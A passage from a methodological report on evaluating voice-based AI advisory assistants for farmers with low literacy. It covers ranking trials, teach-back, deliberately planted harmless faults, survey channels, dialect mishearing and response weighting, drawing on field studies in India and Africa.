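OpenAI's annotators ranked between four and nine answers at a time for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and the company broke each ranking into pairs. Tricot researchers used to do the same, but pairs from one person's ranking aren't independent, and treating them as independent makes the results look more certain than they are. The Plackett-Luce model avoids this problem by using the whole ranking.

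The mathematics is therefore much the same, but the judges draw on very different experience. An annotator has to be able to read, often judges answers to someone else's question, and decides within minutes. A tricot farmer doesn't need to read much and has grown three varieties in her own field for months. A developer who copies only the ranking format and asks users for an instant choice loses most of that advantage.

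### Comparing three versions of an assistant

Suppose a developer has three versions of a cotton assistant: the current one, one that gives shorter answers and one that first asks about the caller's soil. The team collects twenty common questions and has the same voice read out every version's answers. An agronomist removes any dangerous advice, since a farmer may act on the answer she likes. Each farmer picks the question that matters most on her own farm, and someone who doesn't know which version produced each answer presents all three to her. Out of her neighbours' hearing, she says which answer was easiest to understand and which was hardest, then which she would be most and least willing to follow. After all the women have responded, they are told which version produced each answer.

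With only three versions, every woman can compare all of them. If the developer adds a local extension agent's answers as a fixed comparison, in the same voice, there are four options and four possible sets of three. If 160 women take part, 40 for each set, then 120 hear each option and 80 compare each pair. If the agent's answers have a worth of 0.4 and the best version's 0.3, women would prefer the agent's answers 57% of the time, and the developer would know that users still prefer the human service.

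The number of questions matters as well as the number of women. On average, eight women would hear the answers to each question. If one version gives a bad answer about whitefly, the eight rankings for that question mostly reflect that one answer, so the developer shouldn't treat all 160 rankings as independent tests.

Blinding, pooling and private answers can all be used in this design, as they are in seed trials. Blinding may be the most valuable, since hiding who owned which video clip made a large difference in Bangalore. A regular caller may still recognise the current version by its phrasing, as some farmers recognise their local variety. Letters are a poor choice as labels for people who don't read, and numbers caused confusion in the early seed trials. Familiar objects might work better, provided that the developer assigns them to versions at random.

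Memory is a bigger problem. A farmer comparing plots can walk back to plot B before she decides, but someone listening to three answers has to remember the first while she hears the third. The closest precedent is a study by Rutsaert and others, in which 2,400 farmers in Kenya and Uganda watched three videos of a dealer selling different kinds of maize seed, then chose which they would adopt and which they wouldn't. Their choices varied with country and gender, so they probably weren't picking at random. But this doesn't show how well they remembered the first video, and the pictures may have helped them remember it.

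The developer can reduce how much users must remember by keeping answers short and replaying them on request, or by playing only two at a time. With four options, the efficiency formula gives 0.89 for sets of three and 0.67 for pairs, so pairs take about a third more listening for the same precision. Pairs may still be better if users forget the first answer by the time they hear the third.

The order of the options can also affect the ranking. Farmers in doubt may rank the packets A, B, C, and listeners may favour whichever answer they heard last. If the developer randomises the order, no version benefits, but each gets an equal share of the choices based on order, which makes the versions look more alike than they are.

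Playing all three pairs to a few women would show how common it is to pick the answer heard last. The interviewer plays A then B, B then C, and C then A. A woman who always picks the last answer will prefer B to A, C to B and A to C, so her choices form a circle. Someone choosing at random produces a circle one time in four. If many women's choices form circles, the developer should shorten the answers before trusting any ranking.

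A listening test also brings back the snapshot judgments that tricot's designers wanted to avoid. A farmer in a seed trial grows all three varieties and sees each harvest, but a farmer who hears three conflicting answers about yellow leaves can usually follow only one. If the developer phones her after the harvest, she can report only on the answer she followed. Even if the leaves turned green, they might have done so anyway, and she won't have seen what following the other two answers would have done.

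Users can probably rank answers well on clarity, because they know whether they understood. They will probably find it harder to judge whether the advice is correct, just as farmers found disease the hardest trait to judge in the Honduran beans. Adding more listeners won't fix the ranking if most of them share the same mistaken belief.

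## Which faults can users notice, and which must be found another way?

A farmer who phones an assistant about insects on her cotton knows at once whether the answer made sense to her. She needs about a week to find out whether the recommended spray kills the insects. If the assistant told her to use twice the correct dose, she may never find out, because the insects will still die. Rewording a feedback question can't help her report a fault she has no way of noticing, so the evidence developers need depends on the type of fault.

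| Fault in the answer | When the user can tell | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It uses unfamiliar words or a rude tone | During the call | Questions on the spot |
| It recommends something she can't afford | During the call, or at the shop | Questions on the spot, then a follow-up call |
| The spray doesn't kill the insects | After a week or two | Follow-up call |
| The dose is wrong but does no visible harm | Perhaps never | Expert review |
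| The advice slightly lowers yields | Perhaps never on a single farm | Measured harvests on many farms |

According to Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services*, FarmerChat's evaluators ask farmers about clarity and trust, and check technical accuracy in a separate review.

### Visible faults that people still rate as good

People can see a fault and still rate the care as good. Roder-DeWan, Gage and colleagues (2019), in *Expectations of healthcare quality*, asked 17,996 internet users in 12 low- and middle-income countries to rate written descriptions of bad clinic visits. In one, a polite nurse changes a man's blood pressure medicine without measuring his blood pressure or asking about his symptoms. Of those who read it, 53% rated the care good or better. When the fault was poor communication or disrespect, which people can recognise without medical training, the figure was 54%. The odds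 of approving of the polite nurse were 2.2 times as high among people with no schooling as among graduates.

These figures may be too high. The survey appeared when people typed a web address that didn't exist, and three of the five ratings counted as "good or better", so someone clicking at random would have approved 60% of the time. People with no schooling also had to read the description on a screen, and some may have misread it.

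In *Population expectations of primary care quality in 18 countries*, Lewis, Sabwa and colleagues (2026) used mostly phone interviews and found much better judgment. Of 18,312 people who had recently used health care, 84% rated a plainly poor visit "poor", and fewer than 8% rated it good or better. People with more education were again less likely to approve. But 41% of South Koreans rated the visit at least "fair", compared with 31% of Indians and 6% of Britons, so schooling is only part of the explanation.

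A developer can borrow this method by playing every user the same bad answer, introduced as an example, and asking them to rate it. If a farmer gives the bad answer a 4, the developer can learn very little from her rating the real assistant a 4.

### Teach-back

Users can also be mistaken about whether they understood. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) describes a survey of more than 800 farmers in which 33% said AI advice was not easy to understand, and those with less education said so more often. Some of the other farmers may have misunderstood the advice without realising it.

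Teach-back, a method that nurses use with patients, can reveal such misunderstandings. After the user has heard the advice, the interviewer asks her to say in her own words what she is going to do. The question should make clear that the interviewer is testing the assistant. The interviewer might say, "I want to check whether it explained this properly. What will you do when you get home?" Asking "Did you understand?" is not enough, because almost anyone can say yes without having understood.

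To score the answer, an agronomist first lists the points that the user needs to know, and marks those where a mistake could hurt someone. For advice about a pesticide, the result might look like this:

| Point | What the farmer says | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The right name | 1 |
| Amount (dangerous if wrong) | Two caps per tank instead of one | 0 |
| Time of day | Evening, which is right | 1 |
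| Protection (dangerous if wrong) | Nothing until asked, then "cover my face" | 0 |
| Wait before harvest (dangerous if wrong) | The right number of days | 1 |

She scores three out of five, but getting the amount wrong matters more than her total score, so the developer should also report how many users made a dangerous mistake. Her remembering the face covering when asked is worth recording separately, because she knew about it but might not have thought of it in the field.

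The interviewer then corrects the mistakes and asks again, so the farmer doesn't go home with the wrong dose. Only the first attempt counts towards the assistant's score, because the second also depends on the interviewer's explanation.

Some people can repeat advice without knowing how to follow it, so giving a farmer a bottle of water and asking her to measure out the dose is a harder test than asking her to repeat the instructions. Neither test shows whether the advice was right, because she can accurately repeat and measure a wrong dose.

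### What farmers in Gujarat did with phone advice

Developers can also look at what people do after they get advice. In *'Mobile'izing Agricultural Advice*, Cole and Fernando (2020) studied Avaaj Otalo, a phone service in Gujarat, India, from 2011 to 2013. Farmers recorded questions, agronomists recorded answers, and the service sent weekly voice messages. The study covered 1,200 cotton-growing households in 40 villages, where farmers averaged about four years of schooling. A lottery gave a third of the households free access, a third free access plus a yearly training session, and a third neither.

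Nearly 90% of the farmers with access called at least once in two years, and 40% asked a question. They made 22 calls on average, but the heaviest tenth of users accounted for 70% of the calling time, so total use mostly reflects a small group. Reminder calls added more than 90 minutes of use per farmer, though the advice didn't change. Use fell after the first six months, apart from peaks around sowing and harvest. Cole and Fernando suggest that farmers had learned much of what they needed by then, but the call records alone can't rule out that farmers were giving up on the service.

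Farmers also followed some of the advice. Those with access to the service were about six percentage points more likely to use a cotton seed it recommended, and their score for following recommended cotton practices rose by 0.12 standard deviations. Cole and Fernando advise caution about these results because they tested many outcomes, and a few would look significant by chance.

The farmers reported their own farming practices, so they could have inflated the figures out of courtesy. Cole and Fernando checked for this in two ways. They asked where farmers got information about prices, which the service never covered, and farmers with access to the service were no more likely than others to say "by phone". They also compared farmers' reports of calling with a question against the service's records. 55.5% of farmers said they had called, and the records showed that 53.5% had. Researchers can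 easily copy the price check by asking users whether an assistant helped with something it doesn't do. The match with the records is limited evidence of accurate reporting, because the two averages can agree even if some farmers overstate their use and others forget it. Cole and Fernando acknowledge that farmers may still have exaggerated how useful the service's real features were.

Following advice shows that a farmer trusted it and could afford to act on it, but not that it worked. In Gujarat, trust in phone advice rose by nearly six points on a ten-point scale and spending on seed, irrigation and other inputs rose by about 8%, but Cole and Fernando found no clear gain in yields or profits. The service may still have helped, because their study of 1,200 households could reliably detect a rise in cotton yields only if it was at least 11.5%, and a review of six similar programmes found an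 average rise of about 4%. One farmer looking at her own field certainly couldn't detect a gain that small.

The same caution applies to 60 Decibels' report that seven in ten farmers say they applied FarmerChat's advice in the past 30 days. A randomised trial in 600 Kenyan villages, registered as *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, is designed to measure yields and income as well.

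At the end of the Gujarat study, Cole and Fernando tested what farmers would pay for nine more months of the service. They offered some farmers a randomly chosen fixed price. About 85% accepted at 40 rupees ($0.67), but only 7% at 240 rupees. Other farmers named the highest price they would pay, and the researchers then drew a price at random. A farmer who bid 100 rupees bought the subscription for 70 if the draw was 70, but couldn't buy it if the draw was 140. Her bid determined whether she bought but not the price, so she had no reason to bid more or less than the service was worth to her.

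Farmers without access bid about 72 rupees on average, and those who had used the service for two years bid about 18 rupees more. A farmer who bids too high out of politeness risks her own money, so these bids are better evidence that users valued the service than any rating. But both groups bid far less than the $7 the service cost to provide. A low bid may mean that the advice is bad, that the farmer has little money, or that a neighbour will pass the advice on for free. Farmers with more education were also more likely to buy, so a developer who keeps only what people will pay for could stop serving the users with the least schooling.

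### Interviews that don't name the project

Blinding is difficult when farmers already know who runs the only assistant in the area. The Qualitative Impact Protocol (QuIP) avoids this problem by hiding which project the interview is about. Copestake and Remnant tried it on four charity-run farming projects in Malawi and Ethiopia (*Assessing Rural Transformations*, 2014).

The University of Bath hired local researchers without telling them which project or charity they were evaluating. The researchers introduced themselves to households as independent and said they were studying general changes in farming and food supply. They asked what had changed in food production, income, spending and other parts of life, and why. Only at the end did they ask which outside organisations the household dealt with, and which mattered most. Analysts in Bath, who did know the project, then sorted the causes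 people mentioned. Some people named the project, some described the kind of change it aimed to bring about, and some blamed or credited something else.

Five of the eight households interviewed in a Malawian groundnut project credited it with increasing their food production, although the interviewer had never mentioned the project. In an Ethiopian barley project, 13 of 16 households credited the charity's new seed, and all 16 credited advice from government agents. An interviewer who asked only about the charity might not have learned of the agents' contribution. Each study cost less than £5,000, much less than a trial as large as the one in Gujarat.

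Copestake and Remnant admit four problems. People who don't know who sent the interviewer will guess, and the barley farmers may have praised government advice because they took the researchers for officials. Good interviewers who speak the local language are scarce. The analysts weren't blind, so their expectations could affect the sorting. People can't give fully informed consent to an evaluation whose subject is hidden from them.

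Nobody in any of the four studies blamed a project for making things worse. The projects may have done no harm, or this kind of interview may fail to reveal harm.

The studies also had no comparison group of people who knew which project the interview was about, so they show that blindfolded interviews are feasible but not that they reduce bias. Copestake and Remnant suggest testing this by telling a random selection of respondents about the project. BetterEvaluation's *Qualitative impact assessment protocol* recommends blindfolding only "where possible". In *Managing relationships in qualitative impact evaluation*, Goshu, Mvula and colleagues describe lifting the blindfold in stages afterwards as a further check.

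An interviewer could evaluate an assistant by asking a farmer how her cotton did this year, what she did about pests and where she got the idea. If she brings up the assistant herself, she probably isn't doing so out of courtesy. If she doesn't, the assistant may have made little difference, or she may remember the advice but not where it came from. The method still depends on what she noticed, so it won't uncover an error such as a wrong pesticide dose.

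### Do people with little schooling spot wrong AI advice?

The closest evidence comes from India's community health workers, known as ASHAs. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025) interviewed 61 of them in rural Rajasthan for *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*. Most had a middle- or high-school education, and 13% had less. A researcher read the instructions aloud and showed each woman four mock chatbot conversations, then asked whether she would follow the advice. About half of the answers were wrong.

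On routine questions, such as when to give a vaccine, the women said they would follow 85% of the right answers and 59% of the wrong ones. On harder questions, such as what to do when a family resists a hospital birth, they accepted 62% of the wrong answers.

The chatbot's manner strongly affected whether the women accepted wrong answers. A friendly version presented its advice as the experience of a fellow health worker, and the women accepted 18 of its 20 wrong answers to routine questions. A formal version used the voice of the health department, and they accepted only one of 11. These numbers are small, but the results were similar for harder questions (16 of 16 and one of 14). When the women were asked which version they preferred, the friendly one won 53 of its 61 comparisons and the formal one won 11. A developer who relied on these preferences would have picked the version whose mistakes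 the women were least likely to catch.

Some women said that the official tone made them slow down and compare the answer with their training. Farmers without such training might find an official tone more convincing even when the answer is wrong, so developers shouldn't assume that it protects everyone. The women were also speaking to a researcher who sat with them, and may have said yes partly out of politeness. They had worked in health for 15 years on average, and people without that experience would probably miss more of the errors.

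More schooling doesn't solve the problem. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, the first with American undergraduates, in which people discussed five difficult questions with an AI assistant. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. The researchers chose questions that people tend to get wrong, so participants had little knowledge to check the advice against. A farmer asking about an unfamiliar disease is in a similar position, and her harvest gives her late and ambiguous feedback.

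*The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that when a chatbot was wrong, people who trusted it more were less likely to reach the right answer, while digital literacy helped. In *But it sounded confident*, users did not always recognise unsafe medical advice. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) cites earlier research in which Indian health workers often treated AI output as infallible. If users believe the assistant can't be wrong, a lack of complaints is weak evidence that it is accurate.

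### Planting faults to measure what users miss

A developer can find out how much a lack of complaints means by planting faults, which are harmless errors put into some answers on purpose. Let $s$ be the share of planted faults that users report, and $f$ the share of sound answers that they report by mistake. If a share $p$ of the assistant's ordinary answers is faulty, users will report a share

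$$r = ps + (1-p)f$$

of them. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose that users report 12% of ordinary answers as bad, 40% of planted faults and 5% of answers that an expert has confirmed are sound. Then

$$p = \frac{0.12-0.05}{0.40-0.05} = 0.20$$

Out of 1,000 answers, about 200 are faulty, and users report 80 of them. They also report 40 of the 800 sound answers. So 40 of the 120 reports are false alarms, and the other 120 faulty answers go unreported.

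The calculation assumes that planted and real faults are equally noticeable. If users report only 20% of real faults, the true fault rate is 0.07/0.15, or about 47%. Users also differ in the share of faults they notice, so two groups might complain equally often even though one gets far worse answers. The developer should therefore measure $s$ and $f$ separately for people with low literacy.

The estimate is also imprecise in small tests. With 1,000 ordinary answers, 100 planted faults and 100 confirmed sound answers, the 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points. Most of this error comes from uncertainty about $f$, so adding sound answers improves the estimate more than adding the same number of planted faults. It also requires no deception.

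The formula can't estimate the fault rate if users report planted faults no more often than sound answers. This could happen with the friendly chatbot in Rajasthan, whose advice the women rejected more often when it was right (25%) than when it was wrong (10%), although rejecting advice isn't the same as reporting a fault.

Planted faults must be harmless even if the user never hears the correction. The assistant might say "wheat" once in an otherwise correct answer about cotton, or use a formal word that nobody in the village knows. It must never give a wrong dose, and even a wrong market day could send someone on a wasted journey. But this restriction weakens the key assumption, because users may notice "wheat" far more easily than a wrong dose. The corrected figure therefore applies only to faults similar to the planted ones.

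Users also need to agree beforehand. The developer can explain aloud that some answers over the next month will contain small deliberate mistakes, and that refusing won't affect access to the service. This warning may make people more alert, so $r$, $s$ and $f$ should all come from the same month. The assistant should correct each planted fault before the call ends, once the user has had a chance to report it. If she hangs up early, someone has to call her back. Wadhwa and colleagues used wrong health advice, which is riskier, but only in mock conversations. At the end of each session, they told the women that some answers had been wrong on purpose.

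For dangerous mistakes, expert review is safer than planting faults and usually more precise. Suppose an agronomist checks 200 randomly chosen answers, without knowing which ones users reported, and finds 40 faulty. That also gives a fault rate of 20%, with a margin of error of about six points. If users had reported 16 of those 40, the developer would know that users catch 40% of real faults, without deceiving anyone. Planted faults are more useful for problems that an agronomist may overlook, such as a word that farmers don't understand.

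## Which channel reaches these users, and whom does it leave out?

Careful wording and planted faults improve feedback only from users who respond, and who responds depends partly on the channel. A woman who borrows her husband's phone may never get a follow-up call, and even if a tablet survey reaches her, she may not understand how to answer it.

| Channel | Who hears the answer | Whom it tends to leave out |
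|---|---|---|
| Interview in person | The interviewer, and often relatives | People in remote places or away from home |
| Live phone call | The interviewer, and anyone beside the phone | People without a phone of their own |
| Keypad survey | Nobody | The same people, and those who struggle with the keypad |
| Self-interview on a tablet | Nobody | People who see or hear poorly, or whose language has no recording |
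| Voice message | Whoever plays it back | People who can't pay for data or don't want their voice recorded |
| AI interviewer by phone | Whoever reviews the recording | People without a phone, and speakers of dialects the program mishears |

In a keypad survey, the user hears recorded questions by phone and answers by pressing a number. In a tablet self-interview, the user hears the questions through headphones and answers by touching a shape or picture.

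### What phone surveys cost

Henderson and Rosenbaum (2020), in *Remote Surveying in a Pandemic*, reviewed phone surveys in low- and middle-income countries. A completed survey cost $11.97 on average by live call, $7.75 by text message and $4.86 by keypad. Live calls had response rates over 250% higher than the other two methods. All three overrepresented people who were urban, educated, young and male.

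The price gap is hard to interpret, because the human interviewers mostly phoned people from existing lists, while the keypad surveys mostly dialled random numbers or numbers from phone companies. About 63% of listed numbers connected, against 19% of random ones. A developer already has the number of everyone who phones the assistant, so a keypad survey could cost less than $4.86. But *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) cites a comparison in which 24% of people quit a recorded keypad survey partway through, against 2% with a human interviewer.

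### Thirteen health workers and an operator

A channel can reach the intended users and still record their answers inaccurately. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Data Collection on Mobile Phones* (Patnaik, Brunskill and Thies, 2009) tested this with 13 health workers and hospital staff in Gujarat. Colleagues played patients and read their symptoms from a sheet, so the researchers knew what each report should contain. Participants sent eleven items per patient by electronic form, by coded text message, or by phoning an operator who typed in what they said.

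On the forms, 4.2% of entries were wrong, compared with 4.5% by text message and 0.45% by voice. Small error rates add up over a whole report, so 10 of the 26 forms contained at least one mistake, compared with one of the 20 voice reports, in which the operator made a typing error.

Some of the accuracy probably came from the operator repeating answers back, which a recorded or AI voice could also do. But the operator was one of the researchers and may have been more careful than staff at a busy call centre. All 13 participants had at least ten years of schooling, so the results apply more to intermediaries who report for others than to users with low literacy, who would presumably make more mistakes on a form.

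Twelve of the 13 participants preferred the form or the text message to a phone call, partly because the phone lines were bad. A developer who chose a channel based on their preferences would have gotten about ten times as many errors as with phone calls.

### Private answers that people misunderstand

A tablet self-interview requires no reading and nobody can overhear the answers, so it seems ideal for a farmer who doesn't want to offend an interviewer. Researchers developed the method for sensitive subjects such as sex, drugs and violence.

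The Young Lives study used it with young adults in Ethiopia and India. Participants answered by touching coloured shapes and could replay a question as often as they liked (Tanima, Favara and colleagues, 2025, *Asking Difficult Questions*). About 96% of those interviewed in Ethiopia and 98% in India completed this part of the survey. Interviewers stayed nearby to help with the tablet but couldn't see the answers.

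Participants could finish without understanding the questions. About 11% got at least one of two very easy practice questions wrong, such as "Are you under 50 years old?" Someone guessing between two answers would get both questions right a quarter of the time, so others may have passed by luck. Interviewers noticed that some participants who couldn't read had trouble with the questions or the screen. In Ethiopia, the recordings came in only three languages. At least 99% of participants born in each of four regions finished, compared with 86% of those born in the fifth, the linguistically diverse south. Language probably explains much of that gap.

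*Private but Misunderstood?* (Park, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports worse problems among 2,998 women in rural Malawi, where 66% of the women could read, and rural Liberia, where 30% could. Every woman first answered five questions on the tablet to which the answer should have been yes, including "Are you a woman?" and whether it had rained in the past year. Only 62% in Malawi and 70% in Liberia said yes to all five. Some women may have taken the question about rain to mean enough rain, but that doesn't explain why 2% to 5% said they were not women.

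The researchers then randomly assigned respondents to answer the remaining questions either on the tablet or to an interviewer. Women reported more violence by their partners on the tablet. In Malawi, 33% of those using the tablet reported any emotional, physical or sexual violence, compared with 20% of those who answered an interviewer. Privacy may have made them more willing to tell the truth, but the tablet also changed answers to harmless questions that people have little reason to lie about, such as whether they had gone to market that week.

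Mistakes can imitate honesty in this way because most of the violence was rare. Suppose that a share $p$ of people should answer yes, and that a share $e$ of all answers come out as the opposite of what the person meant. The survey then shows

$$r = (1-e)p + e(1-p)$$

In Malawi, women said yes to 7% of the individual questions about violence when an interviewer asked them and to about 12% when they answered on a tablet. If the 7% was correct, the whole increase could come from about 6% of tablet answers being reversed, with yes entered for no or no for yes. If 2% of an assistant's users have lost crops by following its advice and 5% of answers are reversed, the survey will put the share at 6.8%. The same error rate lowers a true satisfaction rate of 90% to 86%, so it distorts reports of rare harm far more than a satisfaction score.

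Self-interviews in other places have also drawn more admissions of sensitive behaviour, but here too some of the extra admissions could be mistakes. In a randomised pilot for Young Lives, Ethiopians reported more experiences of war on the tablet than in person, especially severe ones. They may have been more candid on the tablet, but random mistakes could produce the same pattern, because they inflate reports of rare experiences most and severe experiences are usually the rarest. *Is Audio Computer-Assisted Self-Interview (ACASI) Useful in Risk Behaviour Assessment* compared tablet and in-person interviews among sex workers near Mombasa, Kenya. On the tablet, 49.3% of the women said they had paid for sex, against 5.8% in person. Many probably thought the question asked whether anyone had paid them.

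Park and colleagues screened women beforehand with an easier three-question test, but the tablet still distorted answers to harmless questions among those who passed. This may be because the correct answer to every test question was yes, so anyone who always pressed yes would pass. A developer should mix questions whose answer is yes with ones whose answer is no, and repeat a few harmless ones later in the survey.

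People can answer privately without a touchscreen. Survey guidelines from the University of Michigan describe a study of caste attitudes in rural India in which people listened to statements on a music player. They marked simple shapes on a paper sheet, where a picture such as a clock identified each question, and put the sheet in a bolted ballot box. They didn't need to use a menu, though they still had to match the right shape to the right picture.

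### The AI interviewers in northern India

An AI interviewer can explain a question again when someone sounds confused, which a recording can't. *AI Telephone Surveying* tested one on 104 members of an American survey panel, who had already agreed to take part in surveys. Maurya's experiment in northern India is more relevant, since most of the women had little or no schooling. Besides the volunteers and the plain phone voice, it included four other methods:

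| How the women answered | Women | Average share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| To a volunteer who read a paper form aloud | 60 | 46% |
| On a web form, with a button to play each question | 60 | 51% |
| To a plain automated voice on a web page | 45 | 68% |
| To a plain automated voice by phone | 60 | 74% |
| To a respectful AI voice by phone | 45 | 83% |
| To the same kind of voice, with more local speech and murmurs such as "hmm" | 45 | 89% |

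Maurya designed the last two with local health workers, who chose the voices and the forms of address. The AI interviewer spoke slowly, reassured women who hesitated and reminded them that they could skip questions. The difference between the two designs could easily be due to chance. Slower speech, dialect, reassurance and a different voice were combined, so the results can't show which mattered.

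The larger gaps are also less certain than they look, because the study wasn't randomised and each method had just three or four volunteers. Completion didn't differ significantly between volunteers using the same method, which is some reassurance, but with so few women per volunteer, the test could have missed fairly large differences.

The study also measured only whether women answered, not whether they understood the questions or told the truth. Across all six methods, only 86 of the 315 women got as far as answering the hardest question, which was who decides whether they will have another child.

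### Does a warm voice invite politeness?

A program has no feelings to hurt, so people might criticise an assistant more freely to an AI interviewer than to a person. But the warmer the voice sounds, the more it may feel like a person who deserves a kind answer. Maurya's results can't settle this, partly because nobody told the women that the voice was an AI. Some may have believed that a real woman was listening. (Maurya acknowledges that this limited their consent. A developer should tell users.)

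In a study in Rajasthan, health workers usually accepted a friendly chatbot's wrong advice, which suggests that warmth can make people less critical. But that study was about following advice, and giving feedback may be different. A shy user might need some encouragement before she admits that she didn't understand.

A developer could test this by using recordings to identify users who had an obvious failure, such as an answer about the wrong crop, and users who had a good call. The developer would then randomly assign users from both groups to a warm or a plain AI voice that asks whether anything went wrong.

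| Voice | Report a problem after a failed call | Report a problem after a good call |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50% | 5% |
| Warm, if it helps people criticise | 65% | 5% |
| Warm, if it invites politeness | 35% | 3% |
| Warm, if it makes people search for something to say | 65% | 20% |

These invented figures show why the developer needs both kinds of call. The percentages should include everyone the program phoned, even those who hung up. Otherwise a warm voice could look worse because it keeps timid users on the line.

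The feedback call should also use a different voice from the assistant's. If the same voice gives the advice and asks about it, the user has to criticise the assistant directly.

### Misheard dialects

Speech-recognition programs make more errors with dialects that were rare in their training data. A program that makes errors in transcribing a farmer's question about her cotton will probably make them in transcribing her complaint too. It might miss the "not" in "it did not help", or fail to match her answer to any option and keep repeating the question until she hangs up.

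People also adapt to these programs in ways that hide the problem. In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed 215 speakers of underrepresented dialects in four parts of the United States. Many pronounced words with exaggerated care or switched to a more standard way of speaking. They knew that the designers hadn't had them in mind, but when the program failed they often blamed themselves, which left them little reason to complain about it. All the participants used voice technology regularly, so the survey missed anyone who had given up on it.

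Misheard answers distort results just as mistaken taps do. If 80% of people in each of two dialect groups are satisfied, but the program reverses 2% of answers in one dialect and 15% in the other, the survey will report 79% and 71% satisfied. In practice, speakers of the second dialect may well be less satisfied, since the assistant mishears their questions too, but the survey can't separate that from the program's errors in recording answers. To measure those errors, someone who speaks the dialect should compare a sample of recordings with what the program wrote down. Repeating each answer back and offering the keypad as an alternative would prevent some mistakes.

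Some newer AI models process sound directly, without turning it into text first. This avoids transcription errors, but it also gives the model access to the speaker's pitch and accent. Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, tested eight such models available in late 2025 by playing them the same words in men's and women's voices. Several relied on stereotypes, and the most biased tended to call men "analytical" and women "collaborative". A developer who plans to sort complaints with such a model should check whether the same complaint gets the same priority in different voices, which the study did not test.

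### Shared phones and worries about being heard

In rural Uttar Pradesh, 94% of households have a phone but only 42% of women have their own, according to national survey figures in *Please speak in Hindi*. In the Malawi and Liberia study, 45% of the women in Malawi and 42% of those in Liberia owned one. A follow-up call may therefore reach a husband or son first, and ratings linked to one phone number may come from several people.

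The caller should ask for the user without mentioning what she asked the assistant about, because she may want to keep a question about contraception or debt secret. Once she is on the line, the caller can ask whether she is free to talk. A relative who overhears only answers such as "yes" or "two" learns very little. If the phone is on loudspeaker, the relative can hear the questions too, and answering by pressing a key hides only her answers.

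Others stay silent because they don't want to reveal their voice. Holtermann and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how they would feel about a voice system that guessed traits such as gender and ethnicity and adjusted its responses accordingly. Among those who had never used a chatbot, 43% were strongly concerned, compared with 8% of daily users. The respondents answer surveys online, so the figures may not apply to Indian farmers. But the gap suggests that a developer who asks only current users about privacy will underestimate how many people privacy concerns keep away.

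Voice messages let people explain a problem in their own words, but sending them can use up mobile data. CGAP's *Beyond the Chat* reports that FarmerChat's makers arranged free data for customers of the Kenyan phone company Safaricom. Those customers sent nearly 20% more messages than users without free data, and more voice notes. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but making people pay for data to give feedback seems a bad idea either way.

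### When weighting works and when it can't

Suppose that an assistant has 1,000 users, and the developer sends them all a keypad survey asking whether the advice helped.

| Users | Number | Would say it helped | Respond | Respond that it helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read well | 600 | 80% | 300 | 240 |
| Low literacy, own phone | 200 | 65% | 40 | 26 |
| Low literacy, shared phone | 200 | 35% | 0 | 0 |

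If everyone responded, 68% would say the assistant helped. Among the 340 people who do respond, the figure is 78%, because most of them read well.

Weighting corrects for this by counting some answers more than others. If a group has $N_g$ users and $n_g$ of them respond, each answer gets the weight

$$w_g = \frac{N_g}{n_g}$$

The developer knows that 400 users have low literacy but not how many of them share a phone. Each answer from someone who reads well therefore counts for 600/300 = 2 users, and each answer from someone with low literacy for 400/40 = 10. The weighted result is

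$$\frac{240\times 2 + 26\times 10}{1000} = 74\%$$

This result is closer to 68%, but still wrong. The calculation uses answers from women with their own phones to represent women who share one, and women with their own phones have a better experience. It also relies heavily on 40 people, so the margin of error is about 6.5 percentage points.

Weighting the two groups with low literacy separately doesn't help. Nobody who shares a phone answered, so their weight would be 200/0, which is undefined, and no calculation can recover their missing opinions. The developer can say only that the true figure lies between 61%, if the advice helped none of the people who share a phone, and 81%, if it helped them all (ignoring sampling error in the other groups).

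Visiting 50 of these women at home would help far more than sending another thousand keypad surveys. The estimate for their group would have a margin of error of about 13 points, but they are a fifth of all users, so this adds less than three points of uncertainty to the estimate for all users. The women may give more polite answers to a visitor than they would on a keypad, so the interviewer should also visit some people who answered the keypad survey and see how much their answers change.

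The developer first has to find users with low literacy. Usage logs list phone numbers rather than the people using them, and rarely record who can read. An interviewer can ask people in a few villages who has used the assistant, on whose phone, and who tried it once and gave up.

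## How have assistants in use been evaluated with low-literacy users?

In published evaluations, participants have mostly come through a charity, an employer or the assistant's contact list. Developers seldom search villages for users who can't read, and they have often asked the questions themselves.

### Two short tests

In *FarmChat*, Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested an early assistant of the same name with 34 farmers near Ranchi, in eastern India. The assistant answered spoken questions in Hindi about growing potatoes. (It is unrelated to Digital Green's FarmerChat.) It predated today's language models and chose its replies from a set that two local agricultural experts had helped write. Each farmer tried two versions in random order. One used only sound and two buttons, while the other also showed the conversation as text and pictures.

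Nine of the farmers had taken a 35-day course with the charity that helped run the study, and had been given a smartphone as part of it. Separating them from the rest changes how the results look:

| Farmers | Number | Preferred sound only | Preferred sound with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't read | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Can read but not write | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Can read and write, no course | 5 | 2 | 3 |
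| Can read and write, took the course | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Most of the literate farmers who were enthusiastic about text had been given a free smartphone and training, so experience with technology may explain their enthusiasm just as well as literacy does. The unanimous choice of the farmers who couldn't read is harder to attribute to inexperience alone. None of them used a smartphone regularly, but they also lost track of which messages they had already heard because they couldn't read any of them.

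The farmers' ratings are much weaker evidence. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 4.8 and willingness to use FarmChat again 4.9. Jain and colleagues counted only each farmer's ratings of the version he or she preferred, which pushes the averages up. A member of the charity's staff was present, which the researchers acknowledge may have increased trust. A researcher also corrected 36.3% of the spoken inputs before the program processed them. For four farmers who couldn't read and weren't fluent in Hindi, the researcher corrected 72.7%, so they rated an assistant that understood them far better than it would have on its own.

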